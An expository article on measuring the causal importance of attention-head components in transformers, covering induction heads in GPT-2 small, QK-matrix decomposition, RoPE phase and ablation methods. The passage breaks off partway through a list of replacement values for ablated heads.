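# Measuring the causal importance of attention-head components: targeted loss against general loss

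## Attention heads, induction and ablation: the concepts needed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head weights the earlier positions and copies information from them to the current one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still a standard model for interpretability research, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

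Ablation is the usual way to measure how much a head matters. A researcher removes the head's contribution, or replaces it with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model as before, and records how much worse the predictions become. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to a genetic knockout, in which biologists disable one gene and observe what changes in the organism.

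The measured effect of removing a head depends on the text used for scoring. Removing a head may do almost no damage on ordinary text, which seldom requires what that head does, but still ruin the model's performance on a narrow task such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the input. A *general loss* is an average over ordinary held-out text (text the model did not train on), while a *targeted loss* covers only inputs or positions that require one chosen behaviour.

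### Inside an attention head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of a transformer that most later circuit work uses. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token plus, in GPT-2, an encoding of the position. Every attention head and every MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) then adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. Each head's contribution is one term in the sum that makes up the stream, so a researcher can delete that term without touching the others.

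Let $x_i$ be the head's input at position $i$, which is the residual stream after a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The head's calculation for position $i$ has four steps.

1. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. The matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, into a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 numbers each.
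2. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one.
3. The matrix $W_V$ turns each $x_j$ into a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages the values with those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. The matrix $W_O$ turns $r_i$ back into a vector of 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

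For example, the softmax turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three positions into weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so moderate differences in score make a head draw nearly everything from one position. Implementations also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax, but this doesn't affect what follows. "Attend", "read" and "write" are the field's shorthand for these multiplications.

Substituting the first step into the second gives the score in one line:

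$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The QK matrix $M$ takes two residual-stream vectors and returns a number, which is how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026), a preprint on the algebra of this matrix, gives a reason to study $M$ rather than $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and compensating in the key weights leaves $M$ and every score the same, so the individual entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are partly arbitrary. $M$ is generally not symmetric, so swapping the two positions can change the score. A researcher can split $M$ into a part that ignores the order of the pair and a part that depends on it.

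The third and fourth steps can be combined in the same way. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$, where the product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix. This matrix determines what the head adds to the residual stream from each position $j$, scaled by the attention weight $A_{ij}$.

An attention head has separate QK weights, which determine where it attends, and OV weights, which determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues support treating them separately with a thought experiment. If we record every head's attention weights in one run of an attention-only model and hold them fixed in a second run, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, so the model's only nonlinearity is in computing where to attend. Ablating a head's QK side, its OV side or its whole output is therefore a different experiment in each case.

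### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

Suppose token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again (A B … A). B is then a reasonable prediction for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models make this prediction with a pair of heads in different layers. They called the head in the later layer an induction head.

The first step happens at the position of B, before the second A appears. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends mostly to the preceding position, which holds A, and its OV matrix copies the identity of A into the residual stream at B. The head writes this information in different directions of the vector space from those that encode B, so the stream now encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

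At the second A, the induction head's query encodes A. Its key weights read from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at each earlier position encodes the token before it. The query therefore matches the key at B, and the head attends to B. Its OV matrix copies B, which raises the logit for B. This mechanism works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

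Induction takes two layers because the score $x_i^T M x_j$ depends only on the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$. Tokens before position $j$ can affect the score only if an earlier component has already moved information about them to $j$. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head mix the key of the current token with the key of the previous token, in a proportion learned during training, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. Ordinary one-layer models never gain much from a longer context, but one-layer models with mixed keys did.

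In real text, the circuit improves some predictions and worsens others. Olsson and colleagues tracked predictions of individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* during the stage of training when induction heads form. The models became much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", whose earlier tokens had already appeared in the same order. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both previous occurrences of "Mrs".

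Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition: the later head's keys draw on the earlier head's output. They measure it from the weights alone, as the size of the product of the two matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves,

$$\frac{\lVert M^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert M^{\text{later}} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F},$$

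where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high value means that the later head's keys are sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes. It is evidence about connections, and it leaves open how much information passes along them on a given text.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a more direct check in a comment that accompanies the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models, his team replaced a head's real attention scores with an idealised version and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding position recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact A B … A matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match on two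 preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a model this small.

Two further findings suggest that the two-head circuit is only a minimal account of induction. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a software bug behind their diagram of which heads compose with which. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism for the same behaviour, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their *position*. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the result. If both mechanisms operate in one model, removing a previous-token head may not abolish induction.

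### The repeated-random-token test

Induction is hard to isolate in natural text because a model can often guess a repeated name from grammar or memory. In the standard test, the researcher removes these cues by drawing $T$ tokens at random from the vocabulary and then repeating them in the same order. The first copy is unpredictable, but a model that uses the repetition can predict nearly every token of the second. Predicting the second copy is the *induction task*, and the loss on it is the *induction loss*.

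The same input shows which heads do the copying. At position $i$ of the second copy, the matching token stands $T$ positions back and its successor stands $T-1$ positions back. With $T = 50$, an induction head at position 70 should attend to position 21, one step after the matching token at position 20. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a preprint, scores each head $h$ by the largest weight that it puts on this target anywhere in the second block, $B_2$:

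$$\text{ind}(h) = \max_{i \in B_2} A_h(i,\, i-(T-1)).$$

Olsson and colleagues instead average the weight on the target and call this the prefix-matching score. They also require that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to, because in their models with more than 16 layers, a small number of heads attend to the right token but *lower* its probability. A ranking by attention alone would count those as induction heads.

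Four heads of GPT-2 small recur in this literature. Their labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. Head 4.11, the last head of the fifth layer, is the model's best-known previous-token head. The other three, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads. Li computed the composition statistic between each induction head and every head in the layers below it, and 4.11 ranked first each time, out of 60 candidates each for 5.1 and 5.5 and 72 for 6.9.

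The list of three heads is partly a convention. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five heads of GPT-2 small with the highest induction scores are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Whether 7.2 belongs to "the induction circuit" depends on the cutoff one chooses, and that choice affects any later count of how many circuit heads are among the most important ones.

A high score on random tokens does not show everything a head does. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes the test, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20. The head also helps with translation, attending from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in another, which its behavior on random tokens alone would give no reason to expect.

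### Cross-entropy, perplexity and the effect of an ablation

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.82 nats per token, and no model can average a lower loss on the first copy of a random sequence.

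The loss on a text is the mean of the losses on its tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, and the mean is 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, $e^{0.77} \approx 2.15$ in this example. This means that on average the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The *effect* of an ablation is the score after it minus the score before,

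$$\Delta = L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}},$$

so with a loss as the score, a positive effect means damage. Suppose that removing a head lowers the second of the three probabilities from 0.25 to 0.05 and leaves the other two alone. The mean loss goes from 0.77 to 1.30 nats and the effect is 0.54. Perplexity goes from 2.15 to 3.68. Scored on the second token alone, the very same ablation has an effect of 1.61 nats.

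Li found the same thing on a larger scale after removing only the order-dependent part of head 5.1's QK matrix. The induction loss rose by 1.56 nats, from 0.21 to 1.77, which means the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from about 0.81 to about 0.17. Removing this part from any single head in the model raised the loss on general held-out text by at most 0.02 nats.

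Li also accurately describes the rise in induction loss as eightfold, but the ratio is large partly because the starting loss was so small. A rise from 3.00 to 4.56 nats would divide the typical probability by the same factor of almost five, yet the loss would be only about one and a half times as large. Differences in nats are therefore safer to compare than ratios when the baselines differ.

### From pruning heads to studying circuits

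Interest in removing heads began with efficiency. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel and colleagues deleted heads one at a time from models trained for machine translation and for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Most deletions made no significant difference to test performance, and many layers still worked with a single head. When they deleted heads jointly across the whole network, the models tolerated large cuts, but performance collapsed unless a majority of the heads remained. One therefore cannot predict the effect of removing a group of heads by adding up the effects of removing each one alone.

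*Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports heavier pruning, with a translation model cut from 104 heads to 26, a 75% reduction, while its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) fell only from 28.9 to 28.6. This answers a somewhat different question from the 2019 finding. The method penalizes active heads during training, so the remaining heads have a chance to adjust to the removal of the others. The result therefore shows that a good translation model can exist with few heads, but not how much the original model relied on the heads that were removed.

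Both papers measured quality on a whole task. This is the right measure for someone who wants a faster translator, because a head that does not affect the output wastes computation, but it is a coarse measure of what a head does. The circuit studies that followed used different scores. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on small models at many points in training. They measured how much a model used context by taking the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, which becomes more negative the more the model gains from earlier tokens. In small attention-only models, almost all of that gain came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models and call their evidence there correlational.

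Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the *other* heads appeared to increase the models' use of context, though it did not improve the models. They suggest that many tokens are predictable both in the ordinary way and from repetition earlier in the text. When ablation damages the ordinary route, repetition can contribute more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. The same ablation can therefore count as harm under total loss and as a gain under the context score, even when both are measured correctly.

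An effect describes how much a trained model depends on a component, given one replacement for that component and one metric. The claim that head 5.1 is important omits the replacement and the metric. A complete claim, which another researcher can check, is that replacing the QK matrix of head 5.1 with its order-independent part raises the induction loss by 1.56 nats.

Showing that a behaviour depends on a head also doesn't show that the head helps to produce it. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can shift the typical input to a later MLP layer and so disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role in the behaviour under study. Ablation can also understate a head's importance. If two heads do similar work, and the normalisation before the logits rescales whatever remains, removing either one alone may have little effect, even though the model depends on the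 work they share.

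## Which part of a head is removed

"Removing a head" can mean anything from deleting everything it writes to changing one term in its attention scores. A narrower edit supports a more specific claim about what the model depends on, but it needs a more careful definition because edits with similar descriptions can leave different parts of the model working.

### The whole output

The coarsest ablation deletes the vector $W_O r_i$ that the head adds to the residual stream at each position. All other weights stay the same, and every later head and MLP layer recomputes its output from the altered stream. Olsson and colleagues call this a full ablation.

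A full ablation removes every path from the head to the prediction. The head's output can affect the logits directly, become part of what later heads copy, or change where later heads attend by altering their queries and keys. The measured effect combines all three.

Olsson and colleagues mostly report a narrower version, the *pattern-preserving ablation*, which leaves later attention alone. It takes two runs on the same text.

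1. Run the intact model and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the recorded weights.

In the second run, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the vectors at those positions no longer include the ablated head's output. The ablation affects later heads through their values but not through their queries or keys.

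A pattern-preserving ablation of a previous-token head can have a small effect even in a model where fully ablating that head would destroy induction. The head contributes mainly through the induction head's keys, and the recorded attention weights already include that contribution. With the patterns frozen, the induction head still attends to B and copies it.

The advantage of freezing the patterns is the linearity that Elhage and colleagues pointed out in attention-only models. Once its weights are fixed, a head only averages vectors and multiplies by its OV matrix. Call this operation $H_1$ for a head in the first layer and $H_2$ for a head in the second. Leaving aside the normalisation steps, the initial stream $x$ becomes

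$$(1+H_2)(1+H_1)x = x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x.$$

The final matrix turns this sum into logits, so each term contributes to them separately. Ablating the first head removes $H_1x$ and $H_2H_1x$ and leaves the other two terms unchanged. In general, ablating a head removes every term that contains it.

Even when the computation is linear, the effects of removing individual heads may not add up. Suppose the four terms $x$, $H_1x$, $H_2x$ and $H_2H_1x$ contribute 1, 0.5, 2 and 3 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 3.5 and removing the second lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 5.5 rather than 8.5, because each single removal already includes the shared term $H_2H_1x$. The effects do add up for heads in the same layer, since no term contains both.

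These sums hold for logits, but the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits, so even here the effects on the loss need not add up. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, which are nonlinear. Freezing its attention patterns still isolates one route through the model, but the effects on the logits no longer add up exactly.

### The attention pattern alone

A researcher can instead change where the head attends and leave its OV matrix as it was. *Attention knockout* does this by blocking chosen pairs of positions. To stop position $i$ from drawing on position $j$, the researcher sets the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero.

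The softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining positions. In the earlier example with weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, a knockout of the first position raises the other two to 0.731 and 0.269, so the head now writes mostly information from positions that had received little weight. Deleting the first weight *after* the softmax would leave the other two at 0.047 and 0.017 and shrink the head's output. A paper that reports "blocking attention" has to state whether it deleted the weight before or after the softmax.

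Knockout can be very precise. In a text of the form A B … A, a researcher can block only the link from the second A to B in a single head and leave the rest of the head working normally. This requires knowing in advance which positions matter, which is easy for repeated random tokens and much harder for ordinary prose. Knockout also blocks only the direct link, so if an earlier head has copied information about B to another position, the blocked head can still get that information from there.

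Editing the weights changes attention on every text. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) edited the weights of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how much of the variation in human judgments of relatedness the model's internal representations of the word could explain ($R^2$).

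In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads in the same layer attended strongly from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Rivière and Trott disabled these heads' attention either by setting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero or by resetting both to their values at step 1 of training, so that the head still transformed its input, but with almost untrained weights. As a control, they made the same edits to two other heads in that layer.

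Averaged over training, zeroing the chosen heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, and resetting them lowered it by 0.05 more. These losses are sizeable, since the intact model's $R^2$ was only 0.15 at the end of training. In the model with 410 million parameters, which has 16 times as many heads, both differences were about 0.001 when averaged over layers, and they disappeared in the layer with the best representations.

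A head still produces output after these matrices are zeroed. Its scores all become equal, so the softmax spreads attention evenly. A head that can see 70 positions gives each a weight of 1/70 and writes the average of their transformed values. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives this as the reason for not comparing its counts of active weight components with those of pruning methods, since a head whose query-key side has no active components is still in use. Zeroing these matrices measures only the effect of losing selective attention. If a head always averaged broadly, zeroing them might have almost no effect, even though the model relies on the head's output.

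### Why cuts should be defined on M

Finer cuts remove only part of the query-key computation, and here it becomes important that the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are partly arbitrary. Replacing them by $GW_Q$ and $(G^{-1})^T W_K$, for any invertible $G$, leaves $M$ as it was:

$$(GW_Q)^T (G^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T G^T (G^T)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^T W_K = M.$$

Researchers use the physics term *gauge freedom* for the ability to change a head's queries and keys without changing its scores. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves every score the same. If a head's queries and keys each have two coordinates, its score is $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$. Rotating queries and keys by the same angle preserves this score but mixes the two coordinates. Removing the first query coordinate therefore removes something different before and after the rotation, even though the two versions of the head behave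 identically.

Li checked this numerically by applying a random $G$. The column sizes of the raw weights changed, but $M$ and its eigenvalues changed by only about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. A cut defined on $M$ has the same effect on every equivalent version of the head. Zeroing both weight matrices does too, because zero stays zero under any $G$, and so does resetting both to an earlier checkpoint. Resetting only one does not, because the product of an old matrix and a new one depends on which version of the new one is used.

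Computing $M$ requires deciding how to handle the normalisation step before the head. In GPT-2 this step subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Li absorbs the gain into the query and key weights. He also removes the part of $M$ that would act on the vector's mean, since the head never receives a vector with a nonzero mean. Otherwise, the measured size of $M$ would include a part that could not affect any score.

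GPT-2 also adds constant vectors, or biases, to its queries and keys, and these lie outside $M$. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ the score becomes

$$x_i^T M x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K.$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ remains, and it favours some keys over others whatever the query is. Li keeps the biases fixed in his ablations, so setting $M$ to zero leaves attention near-uniform only if this term is small. Zeroing $W_K$ itself also removes the term.

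### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix splits into a part that is unchanged when rows and columns swap and a part that changes sign:

$$M_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T), \qquad M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^T), \qquad M = M_S + M_A.$$

Swapping the two vectors leaves the symmetric part's score unchanged, $x_i^T M_S x_j = x_j^T M_S x_i$, and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's score, $x_i^T M_A x_j = -x_j^T M_A x_i$. $M_A$ therefore contributes nothing to the score between two identical vectors.

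For a small example, let the stream have just two entries, where the first is 1 if the current token is A and the second is 1 if the *previous* token was A. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 4 in the top right is the induction match, the score for a query from A against a key that follows an A. Keeping only $M_S$ halves this score to 2 and raises the reverse match from 0 to 2. The diagonal does not change, so a query from A still scores 1 against another copy of A.

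If one key of each kind is available, the intact head puts 95% of its attention on the token after A and 5% on the copy of A. With only the symmetric part, $M_S$, the split is 73% to 27%. The head still makes the induction match without the antisymmetric part, but the score is halved, and the softmax turns that into a large loss of selectivity.

The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to that of the whole. In the example, $\lVert M \rVert_F^2 = 1+16+0+4 = 21$, and the parts have $1+4+4+4 = 13$ and $4+4 = 8$. In general,

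$$\lVert M \rVert_F^2 = \lVert M_S \rVert_F^2 + \lVert M_A \rVert_F^2 + 2\langle M_S, M_A \rangle,$$

where the last term is twice the sum of the products of matching entries. Each entry above the diagonal has a mirror image below it, equal in $M_S$ and opposite in $M_A$, so their products cancel. The diagonal of $M_A$ is zero. The cross term therefore vanishes, and one can speak of the share of $M$ that is antisymmetric.

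That share needs a baseline, because a random matrix has a lot of antisymmetric mass. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ hold independent random numbers with mean zero, then an entry $m_{ab}$ of $M$ and its mirror image $m_{ba}$ are uncorrelated and have the same variance $v$. Half their sum then has variance $v/2$, and so does half their difference. The squared mass divides about equally between the two parts, and

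$$\frac{\lVert M_A \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707.$$

The low rank of $M$ does not affect this argument. Only the diagonal, which belongs entirely to $M_S$, changes the expected ratio, lowering it by less than 0.001 with 768 dimensions.

Li's stricter baseline, which keeps each head's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) but randomises the directions, also gives 0.707. Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, 140 have a ratio more than two standard deviations from their baseline, so training shapes the balance. Heads with a larger antisymmetric share tend to have stronger previous-token attention (a rank correlation of +0.47) and weaker induction behaviour (−0.50). Li had predicted that induction heads would be the directional ones, and reports that the prediction failed.

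However, a head can have a ratio near 0.707 without being random. A head that performs a single one-way match, with a 4 in the top right of the matrix above and zeros elsewhere, has a ratio of exactly 0.707. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the model relies on either part; measuring that requires an ablation.

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in the preprint *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, apply the same split to the scores themselves. They split the full table of scores between all positions in a text into a symmetric part, which they call filtering, and an antisymmetric part, which they call routing. If position enters only through the residual stream, as in GPT-2, and we ignore the biases, splitting the table is equivalent to splitting $M$. This is because, with the vectors $x_i$ as the rows of $X$, the table is $XMX^T$ and its transpose is $XM^TX^T$.

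In GPT-2 and similar models, a mask prevents every head from attending to later positions, so the model uses only half of the table. $M_A$ raises the scores of some earlier positions and lowers those of others. It isn't what makes a head attend backwards, though names such as "routing" suggest that it is.

### Singular directions and rank truncation

A finer cut removes individual directions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes $M$ as a sum of *modes*,

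$$M = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^T, \qquad x_i^T M x_j = \sum_r \sigma_r (u_r^T x_i)(v_r^T x_j).$$

Each mode responds to one direction at the query position and one at the key position, and has a strength $\sigma_r$. A head of GPT-2 small has at most 64 modes with nonzero strength, because its query and key vectors each have 64 entries. *Rank truncation* keeps the strongest $k$ modes and sets the rest to zero, which gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the original in Frobenius norm. One can instead remove the strongest modes.

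In the preprint *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) remove the strongest modes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and caption them. Such models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. Tiwari and colleagues propose that the strongest modes reflect general expectations about which objects go together, and that these expectations can override the image.

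The method multiplies the chosen strengths by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ removes the modes completely. Tiwari and colleagues then put the edited $M$ back into the model's weights. They leave $W_K$ unchanged because several query heads in these models share one set of key weights, so changing the keys for one head would disturb the others. Instead, they compute the smallest change to $W_Q$ that produces the edited $M$. This is possible because of gauge freedom, which means that many pairs of weight matrices give the same product, including one that keeps the original keys.

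In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the three strongest modes from every head in the middle third of the layers lowered a hallucination score from 31.44 to 28.56, while removing three randomly chosen modes per head lowered it only to 31.33. The score fell much less in the two other models, from 33.81 to 33.23 and from 34.14 to 33.81, so most of the average reduction of 4.0% comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The random control shows that the choice of modes matters, but because randomly chosen modes are generally weaker, it does not separate the effect of the strongest modes' content from the effect of their strength.

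The same edit in the early layers shows that removing strong modes can stop a model working and still greatly improve its score for one narrow behaviour. The top three modes in these layers hold up to 36% of the squared norm of $M$ in the Qwen model and up to 71% in Pixtral-12B. Removing them from Qwen's early layers lowered the hallucination score by 28.81 points, far more than the edit to the middle layers, but only because the captions no longer named any objects.

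Modes can also come from $M_S$ or $M_A$ separately. The singular values of an antisymmetric matrix such as $M_A$ come in equal pairs, because each pattern of the form $u v^T$ needs a matching $-v u^T$. A cut has to remove both members of a pair to keep the matrix antisymmetric, so Tiwari and colleagues always remove an even number of modes from $M_A$.

Jamil and Kapadia truncate the table of scores while the model runs, without retraining it. They estimate how many modes matter using the *effective rank*, which is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. Ten equal modes give an effective rank of 10, and one dominant mode gives a value close to 1. In the GPT-2 models and Pythia-410M, the antisymmetric part of the scores had an average effective rank of 2.0 to 5.2 on real text. The effective rank for the weights was two to seven times larger. These averages cover only six text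 sequences, and a head may use other directions on other texts.

They then simplified single layers of a standard model with 125 million parameters, reducing the antisymmetric part to rank two and the symmetric part to a single scalar. Perplexity rose by between 0.1% and 13%, depending on the layer. When they simplified layers cumulatively from the front, perplexity rose from 29.6 to 41.7 by the third layer. Truncating layers jointly can therefore raise perplexity much more than one might expect from the single-layer results.

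Truncating $M$ makes one permanent edit. Its modes are ordered by their strength in the weights, whether or not the residual stream ever contains the corresponding directions. Truncating the scores adapts to each text, but uses part of the limited rank on scores for later positions, which the mask discards.

### The phase in RoPE models

Many current models, including the Pythia and Llama families, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For these models, $M$ alone does not fully describe how a head computes attention scores. Pair $t$ turns by $\theta_t$ radians per position, and some pairs turn faster than others.

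It is convenient to treat each pair as one complex number, because rotating a pair by an angle $\phi$ is then the same as multiplying by $e^{\iota\phi}$. The symbol $\iota$ stands for the imaginary unit here, since $i$ already denotes a position. Let $a_t$ be the query's complex number before rotation and $b_t$ the key's. The dot product of two pairs is the real part of one number times the conjugate of the other, so after rotation the pair contributes

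$$\mathrm{Re}\big(a_t e^{\iota i\theta_t}\; \overline{b_t e^{\iota j\theta_t}}\big) = \mathrm{Re}\big(a_t \bar{b}_t\, e^{-\iota\Delta\theta_t}\big), \qquad \Delta = j - i.$$

The absolute positions have dropped out, leaving the offset $\Delta$ from query to key, which is −1 for the previous token. Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ are linear in the residual stream, so their product has the familiar form $a_t\bar{b}_t = x_i^T M_t x_j$, now with a complex matrix $M_t$ for each frequency. Multiplying out with $e^{-\iota\phi} = \cos\phi - \iota\sin\phi$ gives

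$$\text{score}(\Delta) = \sum_t \Big[\cos(\Delta\theta_t)\, x_i^T \mathrm{Re}(M_t)\, x_j + \sin(\Delta\theta_t)\, x_i^T \mathrm{Im}(M_t)\, x_j\Big].$$

Now keep the two vectors fixed and reverse the offset. Cosine has the same value at $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, while sine changes sign, so

$$\text{score}(\Delta) - \text{score}(-\Delta) = 2\sum_t \sin(\Delta\theta_t)\, x_i^T \mathrm{Im}(M_t)\, x_j.$$

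The whole difference between attending backward and attending forward by the same distance comes from the imaginary parts. Li removes this difference by setting every $\mathrm{Im}(M_t)$ to zero and keeping the cosine terms.

The static matrix $M = W_Q^T W_K$ omits the imaginary parts because, at an offset of zero, every sine is zero and every cosine is one. $M$ is therefore the sum of the real parts (plus a term for the unrotated coordinates in models like Pythia, which rotate only a quarter of them). Making $M$ symmetric constrains this sum but not the imaginary parts.

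As an extreme case, suppose the stream is a single number that always equals 1, there is one pair with $\theta = 1$, and the weights give $a = 1$ and $b = e^{\iota}$. Then $M_t = e^{-\iota} = 0.54 - 0.84\iota$. The static $M$ is 0.54, which is symmetric because a 1×1 matrix equals its transpose, but the score is $\cos(\Delta + 1)$.

| Offset | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 |
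| Imaginary part set to zero | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The intact head attends most to the previous token, but removing the imaginary part makes it attend most to the current one. Although the mask blocks the +1 position either way, the removal still changes the head's behaviour because it changes the scores at earlier positions.

Li saw the same separation in small RoPE models that he trained with a penalty on $M_A$. In these models' previous-token heads, the antisymmetric share of $M$ fell to about 0.005, while the imaginary parts still held about half of the rotated weights' squared norm. These heads depended on offset in the same way as heads trained without the penalty.

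In a RoPE model, $M$ fixes the scores only at an offset of zero. Li also demonstrated this by shuffling the rotated coordinates of queries and keys in the same order, which leaves $M$ unchanged but changes which coordinates form a pair and how fast they turn. RoPE also leaves less gauge freedom. One can still multiply the query's complex number by any nonzero $c$ and divide the key's by $\bar{c}$, but mixing different pairs generally changes the head. Anyone cutting part of a RoPE head should therefore specify what happens to each $M_t$. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their edit does not model rotary position, so the modes they remove are the strongest at zero offset but not necessarily at others.

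### Learned subcomponents

In all of these cuts, a person decides in advance how to divide the head. A recent alternative is to learn the division through training. Christensen and Smith extend stochastic parameter decomposition to transformers. This method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents* and uses small auxiliary networks to estimate how much each subcomponent matters at each position of a given input.

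Training has three goals. The subcomponents must add up to the original matrix, as few as possible should count as important on any one input, and the model's output must stay the same when the unimportant ones are randomly turned down. The last goal makes ablation part of the definition of importance, since a subcomponent counts as unimportant only if the model works without it.

The method was tested on a two-layer, attention-only model with one head per layer, trained on a simple induction task. A special token appears twice in each sequence, and the model must repeat whatever followed its first appearance. The decomposition needed one subcomponent each for the query and key matrices in both layers, and one for the value matrix in the first layer. The second layer's value matrix, which has to transmit the identity of one token out of 128, needed 11. Truncating the SVD took more components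 to match the model's output, which suggests that the strongest directions in the weights are not always the ones a task requires.

The decomposed toy model reproduced the original's predictions almost perfectly, and its attention in the second layer matched closely, with a divergence of 0.002. But the divergence in the first layer was 0.385, so at least part of the recovered circuit attends differently from the original. Christensen and Smith also applied the method to GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play.

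## What is put in place of the removed part

Later layers compute on whatever the residual stream holds, so removing a head's output means replacing it with another value. One option is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Other options include the head's average output, its output on a different input, and a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. The measured effect can differ severalfold depending on which replacement is used.

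### One head under five replacements

Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on input $x$. The common replacements are:

- zero ablation, which writes $0$;
- mean ablation, which writes $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$, the average over a dataset $D$;
- resample ablation, which writes $a(x')$ for another input $x'$ drawn at random;
- counterfactual ablation, which writes $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a copy of the input edited in one respect;
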